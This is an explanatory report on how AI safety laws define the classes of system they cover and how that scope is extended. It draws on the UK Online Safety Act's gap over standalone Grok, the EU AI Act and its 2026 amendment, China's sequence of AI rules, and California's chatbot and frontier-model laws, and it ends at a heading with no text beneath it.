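# When safety rules for one class of AI system should extend to others

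## What a class of AI system is and how a law's scope can grow

The scope of a law is the set of systems, companies and uses its rules apply to. A class of AI system is a group of systems that a law treats alike, such as companion chatbots or the largest models. Legislators writing AI safety rules can start with one class and extend the rules to others later, or they can cover all AI from the beginning and make the duties stricter where the risk is higher.

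A British case from early 2026 shows how a law's scope can limit what a regulator may investigate. xAI's chatbot Grok is available as a standalone service, and a version of the model also runs inside the social network X, as the law firm CMS describes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In January, reports emerged that people were using Grok's account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

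The reason lay in how the two services work. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, covers services that let users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. X belongs to the first group. But if a chatbot generates a picture for one person without searching the internet, and that person cannot share it with other users through the service, the picture is neither shared content nor a search result, so the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply to it. A few weeks earlier, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had explained that a chatbot falls entirely outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple sites, and it cannot generate pornography. Because of the last condition, xAI was still partly within the Act's scope. Ofcom was still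 considering whether to investigate standalone Grok under the rule on age checks for pornography, which governs who may see an image but not whether the service may produce it.

The gap looks like an accident of timing. Parliament passed the Act almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that the Act's categories reflect older concerns and fit a chatbot's core functions poorly. The government now accepts that two chatbots of similar risk can come under different rules. In December 2026 it opened a consultation on closing the gap, described in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). By then, eight in ten UK children were using AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*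 (2026).

### Five ways to pick out a class

A scope rule is a sorting test. It takes some fact about a system or its maker that a company and a regulator can both check, and from that fact it yields a yes or a no: the duties apply, or they don't. The fact is usually a stand-in for the hazard. What worries people about Grok is the images, while the legal test is whether users can share them or whether the service searches the web. AI laws rely on five kinds of fact:

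- Purpose, or what the maker intends the system for. The EU's AI Act puts systems for hiring in its high-risk tier, to take an example from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.
- Behaviour, or how the system acts towards its user. California's law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across many interactions.
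- Capability, or what the system can do, whatever its maker had in mind. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines an "AI service" as any internet service capable of generating AI content, however small a share of the whole that content is.
- Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. A second California law, SB 53, draws its line at 10^26 operations.
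- Developer, or who stands behind the system. The AI Act contains concessions for small companies, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends some of them to firms that have just outgrown the definition of "small".

Lawmakers began using compute to define classes of AI because some AI has no single purpose for a law to name. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such a model's dangerous capabilities arise in training, pass to every system built on it, and are not visible in any single application. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so which models qualify changes from year to year. Older standards are of limited help with either group.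 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models and address narrow systems.

The division into five kinds is only a convenience. Schwab and colleagues, who coded legal definitions from twenty jurisdictions, also found five mechanisms, but they count compute as a form of capability and add two others: the kind of output a system produces, and formal designation by a public authority. Legal definitions also mix these kinds. California's companion chatbot law describes behaviour, but the law firm ZwillGen stresses that a chatbot need only be *capable* of meeting a user's social needs. On that reading, the law probably covers most general-purpose chatbots on the market, including many not intended for companionship.

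### When the class and the hazard come apart

Because the test is a stand-in, it will get some cases wrong. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses systems that have the hazard, as the Online Safety Act missed standalone Grok, and over-inclusive when it covers systems that lack the hazard. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, warned that the companion definition might cover ordinary website assistants. The EU has already had to correct an over-inclusive definition. Its AI Act treats certain "safety components" of products as high-risk, and by 2026 legislators had concluded that the term was defined so unclearly that it could cover systems that posed no such risk. The 2026 regulation narrowed the definition to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, excluding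 those that serve only convenience or performance.

The same rule can be both too broad and too narrow. For example, the Online Safety Act covers a harmless chatbot that searches the web but may not cover a riskier one that answers from its own model.

Legislators often deal with over-inclusion by writing a carve-out, an express exclusion for a class that the definition would otherwise cover. California's companion law has three. One is for bots that serve only customer service and similar business tasks, another for voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user. The third, for video game characters, comes with a condition: a character that can discuss self-harm, mental health or sexually explicit conduct loses the exclusion. Some carve-outs have nothing to do with over-inclusion. The AI Act leaves out systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national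 security use, some of which may be very hazardous indeed, and Schwab and colleagues found comparable exclusions across their sample. (Standalone Grok was never a carve-out. The Act's definitions simply did not extend that far.)

Any legal boundary also gives companies a reason to engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means lawfully changing a product, a label or a company structure so that lighter rules apply while the activity stays much the same. Suppose a chatbot searches the web, cannot produce pornography and gives users no way to share content. If the company removed the search function, the Online Safety Act would no longer cover the chatbot, but its private conversations with a distressed teenager could continue almost unchanged.

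### Horizontal and vertical laws

A horizontal law covers AI across sectors and kinds of system, while a vertical law covers one kind of system or one sector. The Carnegie Endowment drew this contrast when the AI Act was still a draft. It described the EU's approach as mainly horizontal and China's as mainly vertical, but regarded neither as purely one or the other. China had written separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

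Questions about extending rules arise under horizontal laws as well as vertical ones, because horizontal laws also divide AI systems into classes. The AI Act applies to AI in general, but most uses sit in its lowest tier, where only voluntary measures apply, and the heavy duties fall on uses in its high-risk tier. When the EU moves a use from the lowest tier to the high-risk one, the high-risk rules extend to a new class, and the effect on the companies concerned is much like that of a new vertical law.

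### Four routes of extension

Extension means applying an existing rule, or one modelled on it, to a class that was outside its scope. Lawmakers can do this in four ways, which differ in who can act and how much has to change.

The UK is preparing to use a wider definition. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to amend any definition in the Online Safety Act so that AI services count as regulated services. This is a delegated power, meaning authority under a law to change that law's scope without new legislation. The Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the technology department defended it in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), arguing that ministers should not have to wait for another suitable bill and that evidence on which duties would work for chatbots was not yet available. Ministers may use the power only against illegal AI-generated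 content and the use of AI services for offences that the Online Safety Act gives priority, so it does not cover content that is harmful but legal. Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers may also exempt kinds of AI service or set thresholds, so the class they finally regulate could be much smaller than the phrase "AI service" suggests. The consultation, open until 26 January 2027, includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

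A legislature can also extend a law by removing a condition from its definition of the systems covered, since a definition with fewer conditions can cover more systems. New York and California both passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, but only New York's refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or to send unsolicited prompts. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, judges California's definition slightly broader for this reason.

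Lowering a compute threshold can extend a law to more models without changing the rest of its definition. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 training operations, whereas the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, above 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the European threshold, but SB 53 would cover it if California lowered its threshold to 10^25. More models can also pass a fixed threshold as developers train with more compute, but this increases coverage without extending the rule.

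The AI Act works largely through lists, each with its own procedure for additions. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act if two conditions hold: the use falls within one of eight areas already in the Act, and its risk is at least equivalent to that of uses already on the list. The list of banned practices is harder to change because that requires new legislation, but it has still grown. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need for more bans. By July 2026 "nudification" apps had spread, and the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, subject to conditions on the maker's intent and safeguards.

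The last route is a new law that copies requirements from an old one. China's regulation on recommendation algorithms created a registry in which developers had to file information about their algorithms. Its next regulation, on synthetic media, imposed the same filing duty on a different class of system, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. The first regulation's scope did not change, so a search limited to amendments of existing laws would miss this extension.

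### Deepening and phase-in

Two other kinds of change resemble extension. One is deepening, which adds duties for a class that a law already covers. For example, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also contains the chatbot power, requires social networks and search engines already under the Online Safety Act to act on reports of intimate images within 48 hours. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) calls the statute the most significant expansion of the regime since the original Act. That is a fair description of the whole statute, but, as the law firm adds, the statute only lays the groundwork for AI services. This is the second kind of change, which creates a power to extend a law without yet extending it. Until ministers make regulations, a standalone chatbot that was outside the Online Safety Act remains outside it.

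In a phase-in, the law fixes the class at the start and the duties take effect in stages. California's companion chatbot operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, but the law has covered the same operators from the start. The EU's 2026 regulation is easy to misread because it combines phase-in with extension. Its new bans applied from 2 December 2026 and reached practices that had not been on the list. The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Many companies will face those duties for the first time when they begin, but the start date will not add a new class of system to the law.

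The distinction matters when judging whether a narrow first law tends to lead to broader ones. Counting every new duty and every start date as extensions would make extension look far more common than it is.

### Three positions on scope

Disagreements about scope rest largely on three questions of fact: whether lawmakers can define classes of AI well enough to last, whether they go on to extend the rules after regulating a first class, and whether activity moves into the classes they leave out. Different answers lead to different positions. One is that lawmakers should begin with a class whose harms are already visible and extend the rules as they learn. Another is that they should cover all AI systems from the start, with duties that rise with the risk. A third is that rules should be based on the harm or conduct, whatever class of AI is involved, much as the Online Safety Act already treats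 a harmful social network post the same way whether a person or a model produced it.

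## The case for starting with one class and extending later

People who favour a narrow first law argue that a legislature that knows little about AI should write its first rules for a class whose harms are already visible, find out which duties work, and then apply those duties more widely. They don't usually think that the other classes are safe. The Carnegie Endowment summarised the argument in 2023: vertical rules can address existing harms without having to suit every use of the technology, later laws can borrow whatever worked, and if the piecemeal approach falls short, its lessons can still inform a horizontal law.

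### What a narrow first law offers

One advantage of starting with one class is that lawmakers can fit duties to a known hazard. China's rule on recommendation algorithms protects the rest time of delivery workers scheduled by algorithms, while its rule on synthetic media covers the consent of people whose faces or voices are altered. Carnegie points out that neither duty would make sense for the other class. A horizontal law would have to list separate duties for each.

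Expertise is also scarce at the start. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the first meetings between the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the companies that had to explain their algorithms to it. Officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials find out what they don't know and can then train or hire people to fill the gaps. An agency that supervises only one class of AI system needs fewer specialists at first. But what it learns helps with later classes only if someone passes it on. Carnegie warns that agencies without common tools may have to start over each time a new department takes on an application of AI.

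A narrow scope limits the damage when a duty turns out to be wrong. China's draft rule on human-like AI would have required a person to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) relay the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final rule instead requires the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If the original duty had taken effect for companion services alone, the mistake would not have affected tutoring bots. But a bad rule for general-purpose models would affect every product built on them, so starting with those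 models would not limit the damage in the same way.

The political argument is that a narrow law can pass where a broad one would stall. It burdens fewer companies, so fewer lobby against it, and its supporters can point to particular victims. Carnegie therefore thinks the choice depends partly on how gridlocked a legislature is. But narrow bills can also fail. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. Very few models cost that much, and the governor still vetoed the bill in September 2024.

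### Frontier models as a first class

Companion chatbots are an obvious candidate for a first class because they have allegedly harmed specific, named people. The case for frontier models had to rest on harms that had mostly not happened yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for treating these models separately: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. A rule that applied only to finished products would come late for all of these problems, so the group, which included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted oversight to begin during development.

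"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones, such as a model that searches for toxic compounds. The paper argues that a more targeted rule would suit such systems better because their harm is intended or at least foreseeable, and it calls for urgent changes where existing law does not clearly cover them.

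The paper also shows that the class was provisional at first. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such severe capabilities. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law, and suggested initially identifying the relevant models by a very large amount of training compute. They expected later versions to take account of data quality and better algorithms. They also called frontier rules one part of a wider portfolio and wanted urgent action on the risks of existing AI. The paper is therefore a good argument for giving frontier models their own rules, but it offers little support for delaying rules for other classes.

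### Proportionality and thresholds

The same month he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing generative AI. The resulting report explains how a legislature might keep a law narrow without drawing the boundary arbitrarily, though it endorses no bill.

Bommasani and colleagues start from the principle of proportionality, which holds that a company's obligations should match the risk it creates, so that organisations have the resources to comply and the burden does not curb innovation. Legislators usually do this with a threshold, which is always a compromise because most risks vary continuously and a threshold has a single cut-off. The quantity measured can be a property of four different things.

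| What the threshold measures | Possible test for AI | Comparable threshold elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with ten employees or fewer need not keep certain injury records |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
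| The impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

The default advice is to set a rule's scope using a measure that fits the rule's purpose. Headcount or revenue makes sense if the aim is to spare start-ups. For a rule against misuse, the measure should be how models perform in tests of the relevant capability. For a rule against large-scale disruption, it should be how widely people use them.

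Timing complicates the choice of measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but gets test results only after development and user numbers only after release. A law can hardly impose duties about training data on a company that learns after release that it is in scope. It also matters whether outsiders can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, a great many may decide that it doesn't.

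On these grounds they advise against general thresholds based on company size. A size test could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built very influential models, yet cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. They accept compute as an easy first filter but not as the only test, and want lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and the threshold.

Their advice on incident reporting comes closest to an argument for sequencing. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because some earlier schemes in other fields asked for so much information that useful signals got lost. The agency in charge should then study the reports and revise the criteria, and legislators could give it authority to widen them. California's data breach law grew in much this way, through several amendments that added kinds of information in response to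 evidence of new threats. These are examples of deepening, because the same organisations report more. But if reports from one class revealed a hazard in another, the same procedure would support extension.

### China's sequence

China is the fullest example of rules written class by class. Five national rules took effect there between March 2022 and July 2026, each covering a particular group of algorithms or AI services.

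The sequence began with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed or an online shop. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, follows the rule back to a 2017 backlash against Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm selected stories for each reader. The Communist Party saw a threat to its control over what the public read. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered workers, and within a year the public outcry had led regulators to add protections for them to the rule as well. Much of the rule came from older controls on online content. The new parts included a right to switch recommendations off and the algorithm registry, which covered any algorithm able to influence public opinion. Companies had to disclose what data they had trained the algorithm on and assess its security themselves. Some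 had to make more than five filings for one app.

Synthetic media came next, in January 2023, after face-swap videos had alerted officials to deepfakes. The CAC reused the registry and the security assessment, tools that Sheehan compares to scaffolding for later rules. It added labels for synthetic content and duties for firms that supply the underlying technology. When the CAC published its draft in January 2022, it could not yet have learned how well the registry worked, because the recommendation rule took effect a month later. A party document from December 2020 had already called for action on both technologies.

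ChatGPT prompted the rule on generative AI. OpenAI released the chatbot five days after the CAC had finalised the synthetic media rule, which already covered most generated text, images and audio. Officials considered that rule insufficient because it was designed for deepfakes, and labels do little to address problems with a chatbot's answers. The draft of the new rule required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. After an unusually lively public debate, the CAC issued a much less restrictive final version, which took effect in August 2023. It kept the registry and the existing requirements on political content, and added duties about training data. The new rule mainly added requirements for services that were, for the most part, already regulated.

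A rule on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, prompted, it seems, more by a need for technical detail than by any new scandal. The synthetic media rule had already established the basic duty to label. The new part was a national standard, effective the same day, that specified how the labels should work. Under the generative AI rule, companies had waited several months for a standards committee to explain how to test training data and outputs. The regulator appears to have learned from that experience, so the labelling rule is the best evidence in the sequence for the learning argument, even though it covered few services that earlier rules had missed.

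The latest rule, which covers human-like interactive services such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Events abroad helped prompt it. China had had no comparably publicised case, but Singer and Sheehan found that its policy experts often cited the lawsuit a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. Companion apps were also growing quickly in China, and the earlier rules, which focused on content, algorithms and data, offered little guidance on them, as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains.

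In choosing its remedies, the CAC drew on China's long experience of restricting children's gaming and internet use. Providers must offer a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls, and must still meet the filing, labelling and training-data duties of the earlier AI rules. The new duties include a ban on virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that providers have completed the assessment before listing an app.

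The scope shrank between the draft and the final text. Singer and Sheehan thought the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. The final version applies only to *ongoing* emotional interaction and expressly excludes customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research. The draft also required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on conversations, a serious burden for developers. The final rule requires this only for sensitive personal information. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the result as softer overall but stricter on child protection.

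The new duties in this last step extend the rules on gaming, because they apply remedies for one addictive product to a different one. They also add requirements to those in the generative AI rule, but this isn't extension because that rule already covered companion services.

Chinese scholars expected the targeted rules to lead to a general AI law, and in June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would start preparing one. Carnegie saw a precedent in Chinese internet governance, where the Cybersecurity Law had been built on narrower rules. The State Council's agenda for 2026 still included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI in November. Wang Ruomeng, a planning official,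 had just said that the government would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a general law. This plan follows the argument for starting with narrow rules, but more than three years had passed since the first announcement.

Other countries should be careful about what they infer from this record. The CAC and its partner ministries issue the targeted rules without a vote in the legislature. The general law requires such a vote and has not been passed. Controlling information has also been a central aim from the start, which gave Chinese regulators a reason to keep going that a democratic government might not have.

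### The option value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. A legislature that is unsure whether a class of AI system needs strict rules can wait and still regulate next year, with better information. If it acts now and the rule proves hard to repeal, it loses that chance. Waiting is worth more when the missing information is likely to arrive soon and the rule would be hard to undo, and worth less when people may suffer irreversible harm in the meantime.

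The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, made this argument in comments to the White House's science and technology office. It expects early rules for a technology with so many possible uses to cover some things they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. Two scholars it quotes, Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, add that customers abandon a bad product, but no market mechanism removes a bad rule.

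ICLE uses commercial spaceflight as its model. A 2004 US law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety regulations for human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. The FAA still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to disclose their safety records and obtain passengers' informed consent. ICLE says that the bar lasted until 2023 and that the agency now has enough flight data to base its standards on evidence. It calls this approach "strategic forbearance" and says it differs from doing nothing.

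ICLE's position only partly supports sequencing, however. It would rather apply general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI than create any special class, and it wants Congress to override state laws on how companies develop models. Someone who wants to start with a law for companion chatbots can accept the reasoning about option value but apply it only to other classes, arguing that enough is already known about companion chatbots. The spaceflight case arguably supports that position better than ICLE's own, because the FAA learned from licences, disclosures and investigations that applied to a particular class of vehicle. A government that waits without imposing any reporting duties may learn very little.

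The comparison with space tourism is weaker on the harm that waiting could cause, because space tourists are adults who receive a written warning of the risks, whereas many chatbot users are children. ICLE also argues that premature regulation is expensive, citing an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over a decade. But that estimate concerns conflicting rules in different states, so it is stronger evidence against uncoordinated laws, including a series of narrow ones, than against early laws.

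Both sides also appeal to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones. ICLE relies on Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who found that rigid telecommunications rules delayed digital networks and mobile telephony in the 1980s and 1990s. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the early internet that the first design and governance choices can last for decades, so safety should be part of them. Neither example settles the matter for AI in general, so a legislature has to judge whether a bad rule or an unsafe design would be harder to reverse for the class it is considering.

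### Whether the first law uses up the will for a second

Even if a legislature learns which other classes need rules, it may no longer want to write them. Parliamentary time is limited. A scandal draws attention to one kind of product, a law follows, and politicians can then tell voters that they have dealt with AI. Companies outside the first class will have seen what compliance costs and had time to organise against an extension. On this view, legislators should pass a broad law while the public is interested, because that interest may fade once a narrow law passes.

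Supporters of starting with one class reply that this objection compares a narrow law with a broad one that might never have passed. A broad bill that fails also uses up political will, and it leaves behind no regulator, registry or evidence. A first law makes later ones easier to write, as China's registry did, and companies already under a rule may press for it to cover their competitors too. Legislators can reduce the need for a second campaign by writing a means of extension into the first law, such as the UK's delegated power over AI services. ICLE recommends that AI regulations expire or undergo review at set intervals, which would bring lawmakers back to the subject even without a scandal.

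China's record supports the point that later rules take less work, and California's data breach law shows that a legislature can return to a subject several times. But Chinese regulators did not need to win a new majority for each rule, and California's amendments added kinds of information, which is easier than adding an industry the law does not yet cover. The case for starting with one class is most convincing when the first law gives a regulator both the power to add classes and a date by which it must consider doing so. Otherwise supporters must win a new majority for each extension, which may take another scandal.

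## The case for covering all AI systems from the start

If a law already covers every AI system, nobody has to win a new majority to extend it to another class. Legislators define AI once, and afterwards they argue only about how strict the duties should be for each use. The EU took this approach in its AI Act of 2024. Colorado passed a broad law the same year but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

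### What broad coverage offers

Removing web search can take a chatbot out of the scope of the UK's Online Safety Act. A law that covers all AI would still apply to the chatbot as long as it used AI, though its maker might try to qualify for a tier with lighter rules.

Broad coverage also makes it easier to treat similar systems alike. The EU's new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent applies equally to an image tool inside a social network and a standalone chatbot, while British law still treats the two differently.

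Another argument for covering all AI systems from the start is that some harms are hard to see. Legislators who start with visible harms will probably regulate companion chatbots before hiring software, because a bereaved parent can name the product but a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is difficult to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. China's regulators did address the algorithms that schedule delivery workers, but only after a magazine exposed the problem. A legislature that waits for scandals may never regulate systems that harm people without their knowledge.

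Rules that cover all AI systems from the start give companies a single set of concepts to work with. A firm that sells a chatbot, a hiring tool and a medical device would otherwise have to learn three definitions of AI and three ideas of who is responsible for it. The first recital of the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) presents a uniform legal framework as a way to improve the EU's internal market.

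Supporters argue that one law can cover all AI systems and still give them very different duties. This is their answer to the objection that rules suitable for a surgical robot would be absurd for a spam filter. Under the EU's law, most systems face few duties or none.

### How the AI Act sorts a system

A company that sells software for sorting job applications first has to ask whether the product is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the legal definition into seven elements. The system must be machine-based and work with some degree of autonomy. It may keep learning after release, but doesn't have to. It must have objectives, stated or not, and infer from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs can be predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, and they must be able to influence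 a physical or virtual environment.

Whether software counts as an AI system depends mainly on whether it makes inferences. Software that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to favour clearly does. So does an expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, even if it learns nothing from data. A filter that merely rejects every application without a driving licence does not, because people wrote the whole rule and the machine only executes it.

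The next step is to find the system's tier. The top tier covers banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the Act's duties. The third covers systems with transparency duties, including generators of synthetic images and text, whose providers must mark the output as artificial. The lowest tier covers everything else.

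The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. One applies to products covered by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product with such components.

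The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The list includes software for sorting job applications, but it is selective even within an area. According to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, the biometrics entry covers systems that identify people at a distance but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

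The company can still escape the high-risk tier through an exception in Article 6(3). This applies only to Annex III uses, and only if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
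- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A program that finds duplicate applications could qualify. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions, so software that builds a profile of each applicant in order to rank them would stay in the high-risk tier.

A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. Regulators can therefore learn something even about systems that are exempt from the heavy duties. However, providers of systems outside Annex III have no such assessment to file, so the database won't show regulators much about hazards that the drafters of Annex III failed to foresee.

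If the exception does not apply, the duties are heavy. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the system so people can oversee it. It must also meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, run a quality management system, and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements.

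### General-purpose models and the new bans

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by use, which left no clear place for models with many uses. Legislators added a separate category for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Recital 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act states that the law should define these models separately from AI systems for legal certainty. The duties of a model's developer apply alongside those of whoever sells the finished product. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

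The Act was not yet law, so this was not strictly an extension. It still counts against the idea that a broad law means legislators don't have to predict which classes will matter. Rangone and Megale argue in *Risks Without Rights?* that the spread of large language models had already begun to make the Act's approach obsolete in 2021. If the negotiations had ended a year or two earlier, the EU might have had a comprehensive AI law with no rules specifically for the models behind ChatGPT.

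The 2026 bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material extended a law already in force. Under the European Union's amending regulation, developers may still build image generators, but a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to produce such material.

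The episode is evidence both for and against broad coverage. The Act's drafters had not anticipated a widespread and serious harm, and had to go back to the Parliament and the Council to add it. But "nudification" apps already met the definition of an AI system, so legislators could concentrate on the conduct they wanted to ban without creating a new class of system or a new regulator.

### The 2026 amendment

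The same regulation postponed most of the duties behind the Act's reputation for strictness. Accounts give different dates for it because it passed through several stages. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, which is its official date. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin.

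| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
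| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn this into specifications that engineers can follow. A provider that meets a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Many of the national authorities that would supervise providers were also behind schedule. According to the regulation's recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

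In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy analyst Caroli thinks that the delay in setting up national authorities mattered more than the late standards. Standards are voluntary, so a company can show compliance in other ways, but the Act can't work without someone in each member state to enforce it. She attributes part of the delay to governments that had agreed to a very broad law and then not set up the bodies to run it.

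The delay also enlarged a gap in the Act's coverage. High-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned during negotiations over the amendment that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. Under the final text, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model with no new obligations, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Systems for private employers and lenders have no such deadline, so two identical hiring tools may face different rules because one went on sale a month earlier. The gap matters less if providers redesign their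 products often, which is likely with AI software.

The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime by moving the EU's machinery law to a part of Annex I where almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation calls this a "sectoral approach". It also tells the Commission to identify, by August 2027, other product laws that already protect people at least as well as particular AI Act duties, and to limit those duties accordingly. Protection is meant to stay at the same level, but a manufacturer of industrial robots will look for its AI rules in a machinery law, much as it would have done if the EU had regulated sector by sector from the beginning.

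One of the few duties that applied regardless of tier also became weaker. The original Act required every provider and every organisation using AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Businesses reported that the strict obligation did not suit all of them and particularly burdened smaller firms. Providers and organisations using AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

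### Whether the definition is too broad and the lists too rigid

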